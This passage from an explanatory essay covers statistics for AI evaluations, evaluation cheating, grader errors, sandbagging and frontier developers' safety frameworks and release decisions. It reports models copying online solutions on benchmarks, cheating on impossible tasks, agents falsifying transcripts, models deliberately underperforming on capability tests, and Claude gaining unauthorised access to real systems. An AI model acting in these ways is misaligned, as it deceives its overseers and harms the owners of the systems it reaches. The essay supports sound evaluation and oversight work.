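where p is the observed rate and n the number of runs. With 2 successes in 10 it gives −5% to 45%, and with 12 in 12 it gives exactly 100%, as though there were no uncertainty at all. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated 80,000 small tests and found that even with 100 questions, this formula's 95% intervals captured the true rate only 92.5% of the time. They recommend Bayesian intervals or the Wilson interval, which runs from 6% to 51% for 2 in 10. They consider the exact method too cautious, though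 for a safety claim a slightly wide interval seems a reasonable price.

*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) presents software that reports no statistics for samples smaller than 15. That rule would leave every row of the table without an interval. A very wide interval seems more useful to readers than none, because it shows how little the runs have established.

### Showing that a failure is rare

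If a system has no failures in n independent trials, the highest failure rate that is still plausible satisfies (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. For large n this gives the rule of three:

**upper limit ≈ 3 ÷ n**

At 95% confidence, 3,000 clean trials support a claim that the rate is below one in 1,000. Showing that it is below one in a million takes about three million clean trials, which would cost about $500 million at the median price of a Zero Energy run. For n clean trials, Nazeri and colleagues' formula gives an upper limit of about 3.7 ÷ n, rather than 3 ÷ n, because it splits the 5% error allowance evenly between the upper and lower limits.

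Small tests can miss rare failures almost entirely. Angell and colleagues sent 313 harmful requests, without any jailbreak, to several small open-weight models. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when it answered each one once, and at least one harmful answer to 74% when it answered each one 10,000 times.

An automated judge flagged harmful answers, and at this scale its mistakes matter. If it wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, it would flag at least one answer to about 63% of requests even for a perfectly safe model. But it flagged answers to only 18% of requests to another model, Olmo-3-7B, which suggests a false-alarm rate of no more than about one in 50,000. Unless the judge was much less accurate on Llama's answers, false alarms explain only a minority of the 74%.

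Evaluators can avoid some of this sampling by testing a deliberately unsafe version of the model and then correcting for the change. This method, importance sampling, estimates the real model's rate as

**average of h(x) × p(x) ÷ q(x)**

over answers x from the unsafe version. Here h(x) is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 otherwise, and p(x) and q(x) are the probabilities that the real and unsafe versions give that answer. Suppose half of the unsafe version's answers are harmful, and the real model is 5,000 times less likely to give each of them. The estimated rate is then 0.5 ÷ 5,000, or one in 10,000. Angell and colleagues could estimate rates of about this size from 500 samples, whereas 500 ordinary samples would contain no harmful answer 95% of the time.

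The method needs access to the model's inner workings, and it can miss kinds of harm that the unsafe version rarely produces. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) instead extrapolates from the requests most likely to produce bad behaviour. Its forecasts held for up to 1,000 times as many requests as were tested. In principle, a test of 3,000 requests could therefore forecast behaviour over three million, if users' requests resemble the ones in the test.

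### When runs are not independent

All these formulas assume that the outcomes of different runs are independent. The assumption fails if an agent finds messages that an earlier agent left, as happened in UK AISI's July incident. It also fails if several questions are based on the same text or several runs use the same task.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, deals with related questions by calculating clustered standard errors. The standard error measures how far a score would typically vary between repeated tests. For a score s on each of n questions, with average s̄, the clustered version is

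**SE² = SE₀² + (1/n²) × sum of (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄)**

where SE₀ is the ordinary standard error and the sum covers every ordered pair of different questions in the same cluster. If a model tends to get all the questions about one passage right and all those about another wrong, most of these products are positive and the error grows. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the clustered error was 3.05 times the ordinary one. The test was therefore only about as informative as 1,000 independent questions.

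Dependence between scores can also make a comparison more precise. Two models that answer the same questions tend to do badly on the same ones, so Miller recommends comparing their scores question by question. If the scores have equal variance and a correlation of 0.5, this comparison halves the variance of the estimated difference, as doubling the number of questions would.

Repeating each question helps less than adding new ones. If a model answers each of n questions K times, then

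**variance of the average = (variance between questions + answer noise ÷ K) ÷ n**

and more repeats shrink only the answer noise. In Miller's example, with difficulty spread evenly from impossible to certain, unlimited repeats would remove two-thirds of the variance. They would remove much less on GAIA, a set of practical tasks for AI agents. Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *HiBayES*, ran several models ten times on each of its 165 tasks and found that, on most tasks, a model either succeeded every time or failed every time. Their 11,650 results hold far less information than that number suggests.

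### Hierarchical models

HiBayES is the AI Security Institute's software for data of this kind. It uses hierarchical models, which estimate the success rate on each task and the variation between tasks together. In the version for GAIA, if an agent succeeds in s of n runs, the estimate for that task is

**(s + φμ) ÷ (n + φ)**

where μ is the rate expected for similar tasks and φ is larger the more alike those tasks are. Suppose an agent succeeds in 2 of 10 runs and μ is 50%. If φ is 10, the estimate is 7 ÷ 20, or 35%. If the tasks have little in common and φ is 1, it is 23%. The model estimates φ from the results, so tasks share information only as far as the data suggest they should.

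The structure also affects the overall score. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 84% on 6,768 reasoning questions and 47% on 1,257 coding questions. Pooling all the answers gives about 78%, mostly because there were more reasoning questions. HiBayES gives the two fields equal weight, which puts the overall score at about 66%. Equal weight is also a choice, and only the coding score is relevant to someone buying a model to write code.

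Luettgau and colleagues go too far in treating two models as equivalent if one model's interval lies entirely inside the other's. By that rule, a model with 2 successes in 10 would count as equivalent to one with 300 in 1,000, even though the first result is too imprecise to tell whether they are. *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* reports that on an agent benchmark, hierarchical estimates of the effect of reasoning effort were four times less sensitive to the amount of data than those from a rival method. This stability is a good sign, but it doesn't show that the estimates are correct.

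NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two measures that a single score tends to conflate: a model's accuracy on a fixed set of questions (benchmark accuracy) and its accuracy on all questions of that kind (generalised accuracy). Estimates of generalised accuracy have wider uncertainty intervals, because another set of questions might have been easier or harder. According to NIST's *New Report*, two models may therefore differ significantly on the benchmark but not across all questions of that kind.

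### What the interval leaves out

Even generalised accuracy extends only to questions like those in the test. GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 successes all came from one network. More runs would narrow the interval for that network, but no statistical model can estimate from a single network how much success varies between networks. The interval also does not account for defenders. If a security team stopped half of the attacks, the success rate on a defended copy of the network would be about 50%, far below the interval's lower limit of 74%, even though the interval had been calculated correctly.

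There is some evidence that a gap between AI agents' benchmark scores and their performance in use is common. Scholars at Princeton University evaluated 14 models in more than 500 benchmark runs and told NIST that their preliminary findings fit field reports of this gap. Evaluators can explore part of it by varying the test. For example, *Few Trials, Many Metrics* (2026) estimates how much performance varies between prompt templates. This approach covers only the variations that evaluators thought to include.

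### Leaked answers and cheating

A score can also be wrong because the system got its answers improperly. A model may have seen the questions during training, which evaluators can detect by comparing its score on public questions with its score on new ones of similar difficulty. An agent may look up the answers during the test. NIST cites a case in which blocking a website that hosted many of the benchmarks reduced models' performance by about 15%, though some of that drop may have occurred because the block also removed legitimate reference material.

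Keeping the questions secret prevents both problems. According to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*, a testing programme that NIST announced in July 2026 uses datasets that developers cannot see. But outsiders can't check whether hidden questions measure the right thing.

In late 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, searched its old test records for cheating. On Cybench, the set of 40 hacking puzzles that SaferAI used in its risk estimates, CAISI found that GPT-5 had used a solution from the internet in three cases and o3 in one. If GPT-5's three cases were on different puzzles, and it had no other successes on those puzzles, they would have added 7.5 percentage points to its score.

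Another way to detect cheating is to set tasks that nobody can solve honestly, so that every pass must be a cheat. NIST describes such an experiment by researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic, in which some leading models cheated in most cases and more capable models generally cheated more. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, the UK institute's 2026 study found no clear link between cheating and capability, and put more weight on how developers train their models. The results may differ because a capable model has less need to cheat on a task it can solve. An impossible task removes that advantage, so it is a good test of willingness to cheat but a poor measure of how much cheating has inflated an ordinary score.

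### Graders that err

Many evaluators use a language model to grade answers, and they can measure its errors by having people grade a random sample of the answers. Bean and colleagues checked GPT-4o mini this way when they used it to screen papers for their review. On 50 papers that people had also labelled, it scored 84% on a measure that combines the share of its selections that were right with the share of relevant papers it found. If the two shares were equal, it missed about one in six relevant papers.

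Human labels can also correct a result:

**corrected rate = grader's rate on all answers + (human rate − grader's rate) on the sample**

Suppose an automated grader passes 60% of 2,000 answers. In a random sample of 100, it passes 62, while human graders pass 54 of the same answers. The corrected pass rate is 60 + (54 − 62), or 52%. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* supports such a correction but requires at least 15 human labels. Disagreements among Bean and colleagues' experts suggest that human labels contain errors too.

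Correcting for grader errors is harder when failures are rare, because a random sample will contain few or none. If a grader misses one harmful answer in five at random, three million trials with no detected harm support an upper limit of 1.25 harmful answers per million instead of one. If the grader always misses a particular kind of harm, running more trials will not reveal that harm.

### Hidden ability and tests that separate nothing

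A model can also score too low on purpose, perhaps because it recognises that it is being tested. In a 2025 review, Grey and Segerie report that researchers have made models fail tests of dangerous capabilities while keeping their scores on general benchmarks. There is no reliable estimate of how often models do this unprompted. More runs don't help detect it, because 60 deliberate failures look the same as 60 genuine ones.

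Evaluators can look for scores that don't fit the usual pattern. A model that answers 80% of hard chemistry questions but only 20% of equally hard ones about toxins may be deliberately underperforming, or its developer may have removed material on toxins from the training data. A little more training can help distinguish these explanations, because a model should recover a hidden skill faster than it learns a new one.

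Some tests can't separate systems even when every score is genuine. GAIA scores each task as all-or-nothing, so a task that every model passes, or every model fails, doesn't help compare them. Evaluators can find such tasks by listing the success rate on each one. Suppose two models get the same result on 150 of 165 tasks, and of the other 15, one model passes 10 and the other passes 5. The first leads by three percentage points, but 15 tosses of a fair coin would split at least that unevenly about 30% of the time.

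### Reading transcripts

Many of these faults show up only in an agent's transcript. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* recommends reviewing transcripts for cheating and for simpler problems, such as broken tools. *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* reports a study of 6,390 transcripts that found refusals and faulty use of tools, either of which can make an agent look less capable than it is. Many of the transcripts were dozens of pages long, so a small team could not read them all closely. Evaluators increasingly use AI to search transcripts, but these searches also produce errors.

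Suppose an AI tool flags 40 of 6,000 transcripts for cheating, and human reviewers confirm 30. A quarter of the flags were false alarms, but the reviewers still don't know how many cases the tool missed. If they then read 300 randomly chosen unflagged transcripts and find no cheating, the rule of three gives a 95% upper confidence limit of 1% on the rate of cheating in that group. The tool could therefore have missed up to about 60 cases, twice as many as the reviewers confirmed.

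CAISI's finding that most models had not used online solutions on Cybench is therefore weaker than its finding that GPT-5 had. Evaluators can estimate how much cheating a tool misses by planting transcripts with known cheating, although real cheating may be harder to spot. They also need to check the human readers, who can miss a single improper step in a long record. Neither check helps if the agent has falsified the transcript, as some agents did in the Hugging Face incident, so evaluators should compare the transcript with network logs and other records that the agent can't change.

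## From test results to a release decision

A developer can have a valid test, reliable transcripts and a narrow confidence interval and still not know whether to release the model, so it also has to decide in advance which results would change its plans, and how. Most leading developers publish these decisions in a safety framework, which sets thresholds and the precautions the company will take at each.

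### Thresholds in use

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has four thresholds, which run roughly as follows in the version in force since July.

| Threshold | A model crosses it if it could | What Anthropic plans to do |
|---|---|---|
| Known chemical or biological weapons | Significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use a weapon capable of catastrophic damage | Keep filters, checks on exempted users, rewards for reported jailbreaks, and protection against theft |
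| Novel chemical or biological weapons | Replace the scarce experts whom a well-funded team would otherwise need | Extend those protections to more uses, and advise governments on early detection |
| Misaligned AI in high-stakes settings | Plausibly carry out sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely | Report on the models' capabilities, propensities and monitoring, and on the overall risk |
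| Automated research | Replace all of Anthropic's researchers at a competitive cost, or double the pace of AI progress | Log and analyse all critical AI development, attempt far stronger security, and get an outside review |

None of the four is specifically about cyberattacks, although Anthropic's filters restrict help with them.

The threshold for automated research has been the hardest to define. Anthropic counts the pace as doubled if one year brings as much progress as two years would have brought before. If better hardware and algorithms normally multiply effective computing power by nine each year, a year at double the pace would multiply it by about 81. In July Anthropic clarified that a model does not cross the threshold if AI is speeding up research dramatically but the overall pace stays flat because other sources of progress are slowing. This is reasonable if the aim is to detect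 runaway acceleration, but it means a company could depend heavily on AI to do its research without its models crossing the threshold.

Crossing a threshold does not by itself oblige Anthropic to stop. Until February 2026, it had committed not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards, whatever other companies did. The rewritten policy separates Anthropic's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. For novel weapons, it recommends that developers have a strong argument that even well-funded groups could not do much more harm by using the product or stealing the model's weights. Meeting this standard would probably require security that can withstand most hacking operations by leading states, and Anthropic does not promise to meet it unilaterally. It promises to delay development only for models that cross the automated-research threshold, and only if it has a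 clear lead or if all its competitors with such models have strong safety measures that it has yet to match.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 sets two levels, High and Critical, for each of three fields: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model at the High level needs adequate safeguards before release, and one at the Critical level also needs them during development. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* of September 2025 sets "critical capability levels" for weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and AI research. It also sets levels for models that might undermine human control, but these are more exploratory. If a model reaches one of the levels for misuse, the company must review the argument that it is safe before general release.

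In all three frameworks, a developer whose model crosses a threshold must usually add precautions and show that they are enough. The release decision therefore depends as much on tests of the safeguards as on tests of the model.

### Anthropic's judgement on biology

In November 2026 Anthropic concluded that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed its threshold for novel weapons. A model crosses this threshold if it enables a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading universities to design and deploy a weapon with consequences at least comparable to those of COVID-19. Without the model, the team would have had to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists.

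Nobody can test this directly. Evaluators can compare the model with experts on separate skills, or run trials on harmless tasks, and then judge how far the model is from doing the whole job.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, agreed with Anthropic's conclusion in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* but doubted that such tests would catch a sudden change in advance. One reason to share this doubt is that gains at separate stages multiply, as they do in long cyberattacks. As a hypothetical example, if designing a weapon took five stages and a model had an independent 60% chance of replacing the specialist at each, it could do the whole job about 8% of the time. At 80% per stage, that rises to about 33%.

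Developers can guard against such jumps by acting before a model reaches the threshold. Anthropic's first policy included a sixfold buffer for this purpose. The company dropped it in October 2024, saying the science of evaluation was not mature enough to determine how large a buffer should be. It now relies on an argument that a model is far enough from the threshold. This is more honest than using a number nobody could justify, but outsiders can no longer check whether Anthropic has kept to its margin.

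Wrongly finding that a model is below the threshold does less damage if the developer already has most of the safeguards that crossing it would require. Blocking almost all biology questions, as Anthropic did when it launched Claude Fable 5, considerably hinders legitimate researchers, but it does not require the developer to predict when a model will suddenly improve.

### OpenAI's judgement on hacking

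OpenAI reached the opposite conclusion for cybersecurity. In August it slowed the release of its first Astra model because it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). In November it rated GPT-6.2 Astra "Critical" at launch. The UK's AI Security Institute had tested a pre-release version from 10 to 13 November, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026). The institute judged that the results on Zero Energy, its hardest simulated network, supported the rating.

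Under the 2025 framework, a model is Critical if it can find and exploit serious flaws in many hardened systems without human help. It also qualifies if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. Zero Energy is closer to the second description, though it is debatable whether its network was hardened enough. This uncertainty matters less if the developer treats a threshold as crossed whenever it cannot show otherwise, as OpenAI did in August, because doubt about a test then leads to more precautions.

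OpenAI still released the model because it judged that its safeguards reduce the risk enough. The institute's result doesn't support that judgment, because the institute had switched the cyber safeguards off. Support has to come from attacks on the finished product and from evidence that OpenAI's vetting keeps out the wrong customers. Someone who hears only that a government institute backed OpenAI's rating could easily think it had also backed the release.

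Critical is also the top of the scale, so a model much better at hacking than GPT-6.2 Astra would get the same rating. OpenAI will need a finer scale, or a direct estimate of risk, to decide whether the safeguards that were enough for Astra are enough for the next model.

### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Suppose the shop claims that its refund agent will lose less than $10,000 a month to fraud. It could break the claim into three parts:

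| Part of the argument | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Fraudsters will make no more than 500 attempts a month | Two years of records from human staff |
| The agent will pay in no more than 3.6% of attempts | It paid in 2 of 200 staged attempts, and 3.6% is the upper end of the 95% interval |
| No payment will exceed $500 | The payment software enforces the limit, and testers failed to get round it |

Multiplying the three limits gives 500 × 0.036 × $500, or $9,000, so the claim follows if every part is true. A reviewer can challenge each part separately. The weakest is probably the first, because someone who finds a trick that works on the agent may post it online, and attempts could rise tenfold in a week. The shop could add a monthly cap on total refunds, which would support the claim even if the first two parts were false.

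*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) lists three arguments that developers typically use: the model is unable to cause the harm, safeguards would prevent it, or the model is unlikely to attempt it. The first is the easiest to support with tests, but it stops being true as models improve. After the results on Zero Energy, OpenAI could hardly argue that GPT-6.2 Astra is unable to attack a small company. The other two arguments need evidence about safeguards and propensities, which are harder to measure, so safety cases are likely to become weaker as models become more dangerous.

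In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI announced that it had adopted safety cases. It now requires a review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and another before release. The first review is an improvement, because a safety case that covered only use by customers would leave out the risks of using the model inside the company.

The people who write a safety case want it to succeed, so they may collect only the evidence that supports it. A company can reduce this bias by paying a second team to make the strongest case against release, and by letting outsiders read both cases.

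### Anthropic's August risk report

Anthropic publishes something close to a safety case for the whole company. Its policy requires a risk report every three to six months, covering all its released models and some that only staff use. Each report must estimate the risk that remains after safeguards and explain whether the benefits justify it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, make the final decision.

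The second report appeared on 14 August 2026 and ran to 186 pages. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) builds its argument about misalignment, the risk that models pursue goals their developer did not intend, from eight claims. In simplified form:

1. Models are unlikely to have strong abilities to act covertly.
2. The misalignment that Anthropic knows about should do little harm.
3. Severe, pervasive misalignment that Anthropic has missed is very unlikely.
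4. Severe misalignment that appears only in certain contexts should do little harm.
5. Safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe from the known or context-dependent kinds.
6. Safeguards are somewhat likely to prevent one from the pervasive kind.
7. The analysis covers the important routes to harm.
8. The risk that someone deliberately builds in misalignment is low.

The structure makes it easier to see how much depends on a few judgements, such as those in the third and sixth claims. If "very unlikely" means 2% and "somewhat likely" means 60%, the chance that there is pervasive misalignment that was missed and that safeguards would not contain is 0.8%. If the phrases mean 5% and 55%, which also fit the wording, the chance is nearly three times as high.

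The claims also share evidence. Anthropic bases the third claim partly on its experience with earlier models and partly on its assessment of the current ones. If its methods cannot detect a well-hidden fault, they would have missed it in the earlier models too, so both kinds of evidence could be wrong for the same reason. Anthropic lists evaluation awareness, which was more common than expected, among the limitations.

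*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026) says that the overall rating for misalignment rose from "very low" to "low". The rating for automated research stayed at "low", but Anthropic was less confident in it. Axios reports that the company's most concrete tests no longer registered improvements in its strongest model, an unreleased system called Model 2. A reader who compares only the ratings would therefore miss cases where the evidence gets worse but the rating stays the same.

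METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports show how much outside checking can add. In *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR found that the February report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk from automated research was very low. METR had much more access when it reviewed the August report. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), it agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed an early-warning threshold. In November the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had activated part of its safety framework, according to Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026).

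The misalignment section got a lighter check. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) draws only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions during publication. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) sums up METR's verdict as questioning the method but affirming that the risk is low. The review can show whether the argument is coherent, but reviewers who see only the report cannot check the underlying evidence.

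Anthropic must obtain a full outside review only if a report covers a model past the automated-research threshold and omits information readers need to judge the risk. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose the company's directors, can request one at other times. Requiring the review earlier would be safer, because deciding whether a model has crossed the threshold is one of the judgements that most needs checking.

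### What laws and public commitments require

The European Union's AI Act is binding, and developers can show that they comply by signing its code of practice. The code's *Safety and Security Chapter* commits them to state-of-the-art evaluations of a model's capabilities, tendencies and effects. They must put as much effort into elicitation as a realistic attacker would, and guard against the model deliberately underperforming. Independent evaluators must test the model too, unless it is similar to one already shown to be safe or the developer cannot find anyone qualified. The developer then sends the EU's AI Office a report explaining why it considers the remaining risk acceptable.

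California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework that also covers internal use. Stelling and colleagues note that a company can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, although it is unclear what counts as a violation. This gives companies an incentive to make vague promises, because it is harder to show that a vague promise has been broken.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed in September 2026, is voluntary. Reuters reported in December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later, so the first auditors may start work before they have standards to audit against.

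None of these arrangements sets a maximum level of risk. The European and Californian rules mostly hold developers to criteria the developers write themselves, so the quality of the frameworks matters.

### Who decides how much risk is acceptable

Stelling and colleagues found that quality to be low in December 2025, when they scored 12 companies' frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, Cohere lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, so known methods could have closed much of the shortfall. The gap between best practice and the median was widest in governance, at 75% against 20%. Seven of the 12 companies scored zero on internal audit.

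The scores measure what companies wrote down, which may be better or worse than what they do. The assessment also gave credit for the presence of a commitment rather than its quality. Most of the team worked at SaferAI, which has its own proposals for managing AI risk and based the criteria on them, so a different group might have produced different percentages. Anthropic's 34% applies to a policy it has since rewritten.

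A more robust finding is that every company scored below 25% on stating how much risk it would tolerate. Many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without defining them. A developer that sets no limit still accepts some risk when it releases a model, but outsiders cannot tell how much or whether the amount has changed.

Companies and their critics disagree about whether one developer can be expected to keep to a fixed limit. Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, criticised Anthropic for abandoning its promise to slow down or stop on its own if it could not show that risks were under control. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended the change as necessary for flexibility, according to Mowshowitz. Anthropic gives a fuller reason in its policy, which says that if a careful developer pauses while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections will set the pace.

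The argument has some merit, but every developer can make it at once. Suppose five companies each create an independent 1% chance of a catastrophe per year. The chance of at least one catastrophe is then about 4.9% per year. Each company can truthfully argue that if it alone stopped, most of the risk would remain, and perhaps all of it if its customers moved to a rival. All five could then continue, although none would have chosen a 4.9% risk. Stelling and colleagues warn that measuring risk against competitors could weaken standards across the industry in this way.

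Anthropic's policy partly guards against this. If the company relies heavily on such a comparison, it has to disclose the absolute risk and get approval from its board and the Trust. But both bodies are Anthropic's own, and many of the people exposed to the risk will never use its products.

Anthropic itself thinks third parties, ideally backed by national regulation, should judge whether developers' safety arguments are adequate. The main difficulty is that most of the expertise a regulator would need is inside the companies, and Ziosi and colleagues observe that the field has no stable scientific consensus. This is a reason for developers to supply the risk estimates and for regulators to pay people who can challenge them. But developers' greater expertise is a poor reason to let them set the limit on risk, because how much danger the public should accept is not a technical question.

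### Checking the decision after release

A release decision depends on predictions about how many people will attempt misuse, how well the filters will work and how agents will behave. Developers can check many of these predictions once people are using the model.

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) describes misuse of its models from December 2025 to August 2026 and tries to estimate how much AI increased the speed, scale and depth of each attack. These estimates are rougher than those from a trial because there is no control group of the same criminals working without AI. They can still help correct a risk model if it assumed that attackers would use AI for a different stage of their work. They don't measure how much misuse went undetected.

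Monitoring also has to cover the safeguards. In the August report, Anthropic disclosed a gap in its filters against known chemical and biological weapons that it had missed for eleven months, according to ai.rud.is. Tests of how running filters perform would not have revealed the gap. A developer can catch such gaps by regularly sending harmless test requests, which the filters should block, through every route a customer can use.

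Searches for past incidents can miss some too. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, found three cases in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to real systems. The company found a fourth, from January, only in August, while gathering transcripts to share with METR. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The wider search found the same four incidents and no others as serious. That is reassuring, but the review relied on a Claude model to recognise misconduct by other Claude models, and it could not catch anything the first scan had missed.

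Incident-reporting rules have a related weakness, because their deadlines start only when the developer learns of the incident. Under the European code, developers then have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach and ten for a death. California allows 15 days for most critical safety incidents, and 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent danger to life. A company that takes seven months to notice an incident can still report it on time. Regulators could encourage closer monitoring by also asking how long each incident went unnoticed.

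Some findings should lead to a new evaluation. Anthropic's policy requires a fresh analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model, and within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than those it has already analysed publicly. Other events can undermine an old result even if the model stays the same:

| Event | What to test again |
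|---|---|
| The developer adds tools, memory or permissions | The whole system, including what it can do without approval |
| Someone publishes a better scaffold | Capability, at the budget an attacker could afford |
| Testers find a new universal jailbreak | The safeguards, before and after the repair |
| An agent exceeds its instructions in real use | Propensity, in scenarios built from the incident |
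| Use grows far beyond the forecast | The exposure figures in the risk model, and effects on users |
| Models reach the top of a test's scale, or reviewers find cheating | The claim that the test supported, using a different test |

Developers should decide before release who will watch for these events and who can restrict the model while the new tests run. Otherwise the old approval stays in force by default, and a busy company can easily put off a test that might force it to withdraw a product.
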